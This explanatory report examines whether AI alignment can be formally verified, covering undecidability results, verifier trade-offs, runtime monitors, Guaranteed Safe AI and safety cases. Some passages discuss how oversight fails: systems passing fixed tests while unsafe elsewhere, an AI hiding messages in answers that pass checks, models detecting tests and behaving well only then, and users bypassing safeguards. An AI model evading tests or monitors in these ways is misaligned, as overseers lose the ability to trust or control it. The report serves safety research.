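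Fox raises a similar objection to another claim by Alfonseca and colleagues, that Rice's theorem prevents any algorithm from deciding whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox suggests that intelligence depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers were. If so, intelligence would not be a behavioural property, and Rice's theorem would not apply to it. This objection doesn't show that intelligence is decidable. It also doesn't affect the result about harm, because that proof reduces the halting problem directly to Harm without using Rice's theorem.

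Some people also want alignment to cover a system's internal goals. The first version of Agarwal's preprint included a theorem that two systems can give the same output on every input while only one of them is aligned. Its evidence concerned systems that behave alike in training but differently afterwards. For example, researchers trained game-playing agents on levels where a coin was always at the end, and the agents learned to go to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Such an agent behaves differently from a coin-seeking one as soon as someone moves the coin, so the two do not give the same output on every input.

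The theorem also conflicted with the preprint's assumption that alignment is behavioural, and the preprint's use of Rice's theorem depended on that assumption. The current version bases its argument on two other barriers. Internal differences between systems with identical behaviour could still matter if someone later retrains or modifies the systems.

### One procedure for every program

The weakest premise is that verification requires a single procedure that works for every program. CSER points out that developers want to know about particular programs. No algorithm can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have likewise proved that an operating system meets its specification, and they can write a program so that its correctness is easier to prove. As with the five-state Turing machines, undecidability for the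 whole class is no reason to think that a chosen system is unverifiable.

This reply works best for programs that people write. Someone who writes a sorting routine can usually explain why it works and turn that explanation into a proof. A language model's weights come from training, and nobody has a comparable explanation of what they do. Unexplained parts of the weights weakened Gross and colleagues' short proofs even for small one-layer transformers. A language model's inputs are also far more varied than a sorting routine's, since people can ask it almost anything. CSER concedes that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and that this is a serious source of risk.

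This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will soon prove much about a language model. But it depends on the size of trained networks and how little we understand them, not on the undecidability of the halting problem. Better methods of training or interpretation could therefore weaken it, even though the halting problem will always be undecidable.

### The worst input and the worst system

Großmann's preprint *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that the undecidability and hardness theorems concern only the worst case. Verification may still be easy for some limited systems and some properties, but Großmann takes the theorems as evidence against a general procedure for certifying alignment. Großmann still considers worst-case analysis appropriate, because a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases.

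This reasoning mixes two meanings of "worst case". A guarantee for one system has to cover that system's worst inputs, whereas the theorems are about the systems that are hardest for an algorithm to analyse. A developer who needs a proof that covers every input to one system does not necessarily need a procedure that works for every system.

Großmann makes a good case that rare inputs matter because small failure rates add up. If people use a system 100 million times a day and it fails once in a million uses, it fails about 100 times a day. This supports proving properties over all inputs where possible, but it is little help in judging how hard it would be to find a proof for any particular network.

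### Are fast verifiers limited to testing?

Agarwal's main claim is a trilemma. No verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, where "tractable" means that it runs in polynomial time. Any two of these are possible together:

- A complete verifier for ReLU networks gives up tractability.
- Bound propagation gives up completeness.
- Scoring a model's answers with a second network trained on human ratings gives up soundness, because that network may not match what people actually want.

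For ReLU networks, the trilemma follows from the NP-completeness of reachability, assuming that P is not equal to NP.

The current version presents two barriers that it calls independent. The first is that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time, and the second is that no sound polynomial-time verifier is complete. These are logically the same statement, because each rules out having all three properties at once. Only the reasons given for them differ, with the first based on computational complexity and the second on the limits of testing a system on finitely many inputs.

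The second reason applies only to verifiers that treat the system as a black box. The first version of the preprint assumed that a polynomial-time procedure can use only finitely many test inputs, but this overlooks methods that read the weights. Interval arithmetic, for example, covers infinitely many inputs in a single calculation.

Agarwal's experiment tests whether interval arithmetic can verify a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units. The network's output is meant to be at least 0.5 throughout the square where both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. The verifier certified a box covering 49 per cent of this square, but failed on boxes covering 64 per cent or more. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the trilemma. However, the network was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may fall below 0.5 somewhere in the square, in which case the verifier would be right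 not to certify all of it.

A complete verifier could answer this question exactly and almost immediately. With two inputs, 32 ReLU units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces on which the network is linear, so the verifier would need to solve at most 529 small linear problems. The trilemma describes how the required computation grows over all networks, so it does not rule out a fast, exact answer for this one.

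Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar assumption in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint from June 2026. (AGI usually means an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) The preprint considers verifiers that observe a system on a finite set of inputs, chosen in advance, and approve it if all the behaviour they observe is correct. For any such verifier, one can build a system that behaves safely on exactly those inputs and unsafely on all others. The system can even change whenever the tests change, so that it always passes and is always unsafe.

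This is a fair warning about fixed safety tests. But Gumbau Mezquita also claims that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a bounded part of the system's behaviour. The automata method is a counterexample because it covers logs of every length by examining the agent's transitions.

Testing is still the main tool developers have for language models. Agarwal offers useful practical advice that a safety claim should specify which of the three properties it gives up, which inputs it covers and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal notes that this figure comes from an internal test set and gives no guarantee about how the model responds to other prompts.

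### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite hardware

One response to Rice's theorem is that real machines are finite. Melo and colleagues, for example, propose building AI only from machines that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. Sentences of first-order logic describe objects and the relations between them. One example is "every computer has a cable to some other computer". A finite structure is a finite set of objects with such relations.

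In the proof, each Turing machine M has a sentence $\varphi_M$ that describes a complete halting run. The objects stand for moments in time and cells on the tape, and the relations record the machine's state, its head position and the symbol in each cell at each moment. A halting run uses only finitely many moments and cells, so $\varphi_M$ is true in some finite structure if and only if M halts. Therefore, "not $\varphi_M$" is true in all finite structures if and only if M runs forever.

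In a preprint, Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible hardware configuration and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. Gumbau Mezquita grants that safety is decidable for any one fixed structure, which is the case that matters to a developer running a particular agent on a particular computer. If the hardware has a maximum size, there are only finitely many structures to consider, and the problem is decidable for all of them together.

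Some sentences are easy to prove even when structures have no maximum size. For example, "If every outgoing message passes through the filter, then no outgoing message avoids the filter" is true in every structure and has a one-line proof.

According to the preprint, verification can be PSPACE-hard even for a fixed structure, so some specifications have no sub-exponential verification method unless P equals PSPACE. This conclusion is too strong, because P and PSPACE being different would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms for PSPACE-hard problems. Sub-exponential algorithms could still exist.

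### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also considers an AI that rewrites its own program, using a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. The preprint proves that for certain rules and safety properties, no algorithm can decide whether a program and its successor both have the property or both lack it. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having a successor with the same safety status.

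The preprint then concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a program's successor will be safe, even if we know the current program is. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

The preprint's own example shows that this conclusion does not follow. In the example, *P* is the property of halting on every input, and Φ turns each program into one that can halt only on input 0, so no successor has *P*. If we know that the current program has *P*, we therefore also know that its successor lacks it. Whether the current program has *P* is undecidable, but the conclusion assumes we already know that it does.

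Other rules do produce the difficulty that Gumbau Mezquita describes. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0. On input 0, its successor first runs the old program on input 1 and then outputs 0. The successor is safe if and only if the old program halts on input 1. Knowing that the old program is safe doesn't help, because its safety depends only on what it does on input 0.

Some rules also preserve safety while behaviour keeps changing. If no modification can remove or bypass a filter that blocks forbidden outputs, every successor also blocks those outputs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies when a designer limits the permitted modifications, but thinks such limits sacrifice some of the system's ability to improve itself.

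The preprint also argues that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another, as in proposals where AI systems debate in front of a judge, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as expressive as the system it checks and would then need its own supervisor. But checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, so a capable AI could supply a proof of its own safety to a simple checker such as Coq. The preprint's theorem also assumes that each supervisor modifies itself, which a proof checker does not need to do.

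### The specification gap

Rice's theorem assumes a definite set of acceptable functions. The log rule provides one, because every log either follows it or breaks it, but there is no agreed formal definition of honesty or harm. Fox distinguishes between finding out what people want from AI systems and stating it precisely enough for a machine. Fox also cites Bertrand Russell's view that whatever we make precise ends up far from what we originally meant.

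Rice's theorem covers every precise, non-trivial behavioural definition of harm, so leaving the term vague does not make the problem decidable. But someone has to choose a definition before the theorem can apply, and a proof based on the wrong one is of little use, even if it is easy to find.

Even when every computational question about a system is decidable, we may need facts about the outside world to know whether it misleads anyone. Consider a museum's chatbot that recognises 1,000 questions and has one stored answer for each. A program can check any formal property of the chatbot by reading its table of answers. But if one answer is "The museum is open today", the table can't show whether that is true, because it depends on the day.

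Großmann gives a more serious example. An AI helps a pharmaceutical company optimise how a protein binds to its target, which seems harmless. If a new pathogen later turns out to depend on a very similar interaction, the same help could become dangerous because of a fact that nobody knew when the AI gave it.

A verifier can account for the outside world by using a mathematical model of it. Großmann discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and notes that its guarantees hold only if the specification and the model are good enough. A calendar of opening days would be a good enough model for the museum, but no such model exists for the effects of arbitrary advice on society.

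People also disagree about values, and their values change. Großmann adds that AI systems may influence the values people use to judge them. Judging alignment by consequences also leaves open how long to wait before judging. If an AI had invented the transformer in 2000, people at the time might have considered that perfectly aligned. If transformers caused severe harm decades later, the same action would be misaligned in retrospect.

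One way to get a precise specification is to train a second network to predict human approval and require the first network's outputs to score above some threshold. For feedforward ReLU networks, verification is then decidable, because the two can be joined into one larger network. But the proof would show only that the first network's outputs score above the threshold. If the second network scores a persuasive falsehood that highly, the first can output it and still meet the specification.

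Großmann accepts that developers can explicitly specify some narrower requirements, such as restricting an agent to a list of approved actions. A proof could then establish that the agent takes only those actions. But if "send an email" is on the list, the agent could send any email, including a fraudulent one, and still meet the proven requirement.

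## Designing systems whose properties can be checked

Rice's theorem applies to a verifier that must handle every program in a Turing-complete class. Developers have an easier task because they can choose to build a program that comes with a proof.

### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A checker tests the list line by line, so it always halts. Finding a proof is much harder, and the search may never end.

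Suppose an agent can run any program, but only two routines can write to the log from the earlier examples. The first waits for the user to confirm, then writes c and sets a flag to 1. The second deletes a file and writes d, but only if the flag is 1. The flag starts at 0, and only the first routine can change it.

To prove that no d comes before the first c, it is enough to show that the log contains a c whenever the flag is 1. This condition is true at the start, and neither routine can make it false. The checker only has to examine the two routines and the barrier that protects them. Whether the agent ever deletes a file is still undecidable in general.

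*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. An untrusted AI could therefore write both a program and its proof, and people would only have to understand the checker and read the statement being proved to make sure it is the right one.

### Machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue for building alignment into a system's architecture instead of testing for it afterwards. They study inner alignment, which they define as whether a model meets a precisely stated objective. A judge function *J*(*i*, *o*) represents the objective by approving or rejecting output *o* on input *i*. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every model whether *J* approves all its outputs.

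Melo and colleagues illustrate this with a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. Such a model has to contain the verifier, so the example doesn't apply when the verifier is too big to fit inside the model. Melo and colleagues reply that the bigger computer needed to run such a verifier would need a still bigger one to verify it, and so on. But a developer who wants to verify only the first system doesn't need to verify the bigger computer, provided that the verifier's answers come with proofs that a small, trusted program can check.

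One proposal is to start with a finite set of models and operations that people have proved aligned, and to build everything else by combining them. This yields infinitely many aligned systems, as long as every operation preserves alignment. Halting is easy to preserve, because running one halting program after another gives a program that halts. Other properties may not be preserved. For example, if two agents each delete at most one file, running both can delete two.

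Robustness is a more useful property that can still be checked if the network is designed for it. If no layer increases the distance between any two points, the whole network doesn't either. Then, if the winning label's score leads every other score by *m*, no change to the input smaller than *m*/√2 can alter the label. A single run of the network is therefore enough to prove local robustness, with no search over ReLU units. The drawback is that training has to find good weights within this restriction.

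Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that runs the judge on each output and substitutes a harmless default if the judge rejects it. The filtered output satisfies *J* whatever the model's weights are, provided the model halts and gives the judge an output to examine. A language model with a limit on output length always halts, but an agent that calls it in a loop may not. They therefore add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

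They also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true when inputs have a fixed length, as they assume in their main example, but not for every halting program that accepts inputs of any length.

Even where the claim is true, the check may be far too slow. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting running time to about 2⁸⁰ steps. A run of that length would take two weeks at a billion billion steps per second. Ten characters of text, at 8 bits each, already give 2⁸⁰ possible inputs.

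Halting also isn't evidence of good behaviour, since an agent can delete every file and then stop. Melo and colleagues accept that halting doesn't guarantee alignment, and that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

### Programs that compile to transformers

A developer can also write a program in a language designed for verification and then turn it into a network. C-RASP is a small language for programs that read strings, and Yang and Chiang have shown how to compile such programs into softmax transformers. Its central operation, #, counts the positions so far at which some condition was true. This program checks the stricter log rule, under which each deletion uses up one earlier confirmation:

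```
C  = #c           confirmations so far
D  = #d           deletions so far
V  = C < D        too many deletions here
OK = (#V = 0)     never too many so far
```

The program accepts a log if OK is true at the last token. It rejects "cddc", because the second deletion makes V true and #V never returns to zero:

| | c | d | d | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
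| V | False | False | True | False |
| OK | True | True | False | False |

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, built the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. They translate each program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is an endless stream of values. A count becomes its own previous value plus 1 or 0. Because the input string is finite, the translation marks where it ends and fills the rest of the stream with a dummy symbol. They then use an existing tool, Kind 2, to try to prove that a given condition holds at every position.

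For example, we might want to prove that every log this program accepts also follows the original rule, that no d comes before the first c. Let W be true at any d with no c so far. At such a position C = 0 and D is at least 1, so V is also true. Each token that increases #W therefore increases #V too. If #V is 0 at the end, so is #W, and the log follows the original rule. This argument covers logs of every length, even though the counters have no upper limit and a finite graph search could not check all their values.

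If the condition fails, Kind 2 can return a string as a counterexample. Jiang and colleagues cite a proof that it is undecidable whether a C-RASP program recognises even a trivial language, so Kind 2 can't settle every case. C-RASP programs always halt, so they are another exception to Melo and colleagues' claim.

Jiang and colleagues used the verifier in two experiments on 18 languages, with a limit of 300 seconds. In the first, a random search looked for a smaller program equivalent to a given one. Kind 2 checked each candidate, and any counterexamples were fed back into the search, which succeeded for 15 languages. In the second, the search looked for a program that fit labelled examples and accepted only strings allowed by a given specification. It succeeded for 11 languages.

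The specification can still be wrong. Jiang and colleagues describe their "Majority" language as the strings with at least as many a's as b's, but the program they print for it tests whether #a ≤ #b, so it rejects "aab". A proof that another program is equivalent to this one would show only that both make the same mistake.

These proofs are about programs that people or a search procedure wrote, and they carry over to a transformer only if the compilation is correct and the hardware's rounding doesn't change the result. They also don't help with an existing language model. Jiang and colleagues note that current translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for certain idealised transformers.

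### Constraining a model's output

If the requirement concerns only the form of the output, a developer can restrict the output instead of verifying the network. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A separate program runs an automaton on the text so far, sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest.

Suppose that, under the original log rule, the automaton is in its waiting state and the model gives o a probability of 0.2, c 0.1 and d 0.7. The program removes d and rescales the rest, leaving o with 2/3 and c with 1/3. After the first c, the automaton moves to its permitted state and d becomes available. Because the program always removes d before then, no choice of weights can make the model break the rule.

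The same method works with a grammar if the program also tracks a stack, for example to make sure that every bracket closes. The program must allow a token only if a valid ending is still possible within the length limit. With three brackets open and three tokens left, it can allow only closing brackets.

In the log example, however, c is supposed to record that a user confirmed something. The constraint raises the probability that the model writes c from 0.1 to 0.33 whether or not anyone confirmed anything, so the log has the right form but may be false. To prevent this, the developer has to let only the user interface write c, as in the agent with the flag.

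Constraints can also change the relative probabilities of valid outputs. Suppose a model begins 90 per cent of its commands with "copy" and the rest with "move", and only 1 per cent of the "copy" commands are valid, while all the "move" commands are. About 8 per cent of its valid commands then begin with "copy". If a program enforces validity by masking tokens one at a time, 90 per cent of the commands still begin with "copy", and the model has to complete them in valid ways that it would rarely have produced without the constraint.

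### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor watches a system as it runs and can stop it before its next action. Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor with no other powers can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is one that a run can violate only at a definite point, after which nothing can undo the violation.

To see why, suppose the monitor must stop every bad run without interrupting any good one. It has to stop each bad run after a finite number of steps, based only on the steps so far. If a good run could begin with the same steps, the monitor would stop that run too. So every bad run must reach a point after which no continuation can make it good.

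The log rule is a safety property, but "every request eventually gets an answer" is not, because after any finite wait the answer might still come. Adding a deadline of ten steps makes it a safety property, but the monitor can only stop the system when the deadline arrives, and the user still has no answer. The monitor also cannot generally check fairness between two loan applicants, because that requires comparing two runs and the monitor observes only one.

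Schneider's result is only an upper limit, because a monitor can't enforce every safety property. For example, a rule might allow a system to print the number *n* only if the *n*th Turing machine runs forever. Each violation happens at a definite moment, but recognising one would require the monitor to solve the halting problem.

Melo and colleagues' filter can replace an output as well as block it, so it has more power than Schneider's monitor. This matters when stopping is dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft in flight. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann, a co-author of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system for as long as a simpler backup controller could still bring it to safety.

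Suppose a car travels at a steady 20 metres per second and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks the distance to an obstacle every tenth of a second, during which the car covers 2 metres. At 43 metres it lets the advanced controller continue, since 41 metres will remain at the next check. At 41 metres it must switch to the backup controller. Nobody has to verify the advanced controller, which could be a large neural network.

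But the guarantee depends on how quickly the car can brake. On ice, it might slow at only 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres to stop, so the monitor would intervene much too late.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues make such assumptions explicit. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that it meets its safety specification according to a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. They rank the possible versions of all three components:

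| Component | Low level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification | People judge by intuition | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated attacks that use the system's internal states | A proof short enough for people to read |

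The guarantee can be a proven upper limit on the probability of harm or, in weaker versions, an estimate that becomes reliable only with enough computation. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it.

One example is translating a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to avoid certain security flaws, while the world model defines which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. This is close to ordinary software verification. Two other examples, a household robot and a medical adviser, need models of homes, people and diseases, which are much harder to write.

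Dalrymple and colleagues also show how an error in the world model weakens a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps guarantees safety with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε is one in a million and a controller acts ten times a second, the guarantee is about 96 per cent for an hour but only 42 per cent for a day.

### Dickson's objections

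Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will soon obtain strong proofs about the AI threats that matter most, because proofs apply to symbols and those threats involve the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Mars lander that delivered the Perseverance rover, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. Even perfect software would therefore leave a failure rate of around 40 per cent.

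Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it can't produce anything harmful. Predicting exactly what a new virus does would mean simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single minimal cell for 20 simulated minutes. The starting data would be just as hard to get. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a whole brain would need more than a zettabyte, or a trillion gigabytes.

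Ammann replies that a world model can be vague as long as it never rules out something that could really happen. For instance, one could show that a virus can't infect people by checking that no pairing of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells lets it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as bound propagation fails to verify some networks that do have the desired property.

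This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but someone still has to predict protein interactions with guaranteed error bounds. The check also covers only infection, while Dickson mentions harmful DNA that someone inserts directly into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds considers the biology far beyond current science. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other safety work.

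Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must itself be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The AI's predictions may also come from a network that nobody can audit.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine they are using, or the chatbot they reach over the internet. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These could link a proof to a particular system, but everyone would then have to trust the hardware.

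A clever AI could also hide a message in an answer that passes every check. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, its choice could convey ten bits. The requirement can't be met for many useful tasks, such as designing a machine or writing a report, because they have no single correct answer.

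The two sides disagree less about chatbots. Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to make them safe, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification. She recommends it for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could build the sound model of human psychology needed to prove that an AI won't manipulate people.

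### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in this report is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AIs. It hoped for the kind of quantitative guarantee that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

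ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a narrower programme, following a revised plan in May 2026. Ammann now directs the programme, which funds open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents write formally verified software and models. Its main application is now cybersecurity. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for systems that interact with the physical world, although the first-round projects continue. One of these teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

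ARIA says it made the change because AI advanced faster than it had expected. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. It now considers that hypothesis false. The change moves the programme towards software, where the world model is easiest to write. ARIA's explanation is not an admission that Dickson was right about world models, and ARIA still lists energy grids and clinical trials as possible applications.

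### Safety cases

When nobody can prove a system safe, its developers can offer a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include a proof, along with test results, monitoring and limits on what the system can do. Dalrymple and colleagues want the argument to be quantitative, so that society can set a maximum acceptable risk.

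Developers' tests can miss serious faults, even when they include red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car fails less than once per million miles, it would have to drive about three million miles without a failure, in conditions like those it will meet in use. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one million miles without a failure would show that the rate is probably below this limit, but a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of passing that test.

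A safety case can also combine evidence about separate safeguards. If two detectors each miss one attack in 1,000, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a million will get past both. But if one attack in 10,000 uses a trick that fools both, the combined failure rate is at least 100 times higher than that. Two language models trained on similar text could easily share such a weakness.

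The hardest assumption to justify is that a system will behave in use as it did in testing, because it may detect tests and behave well only during them.
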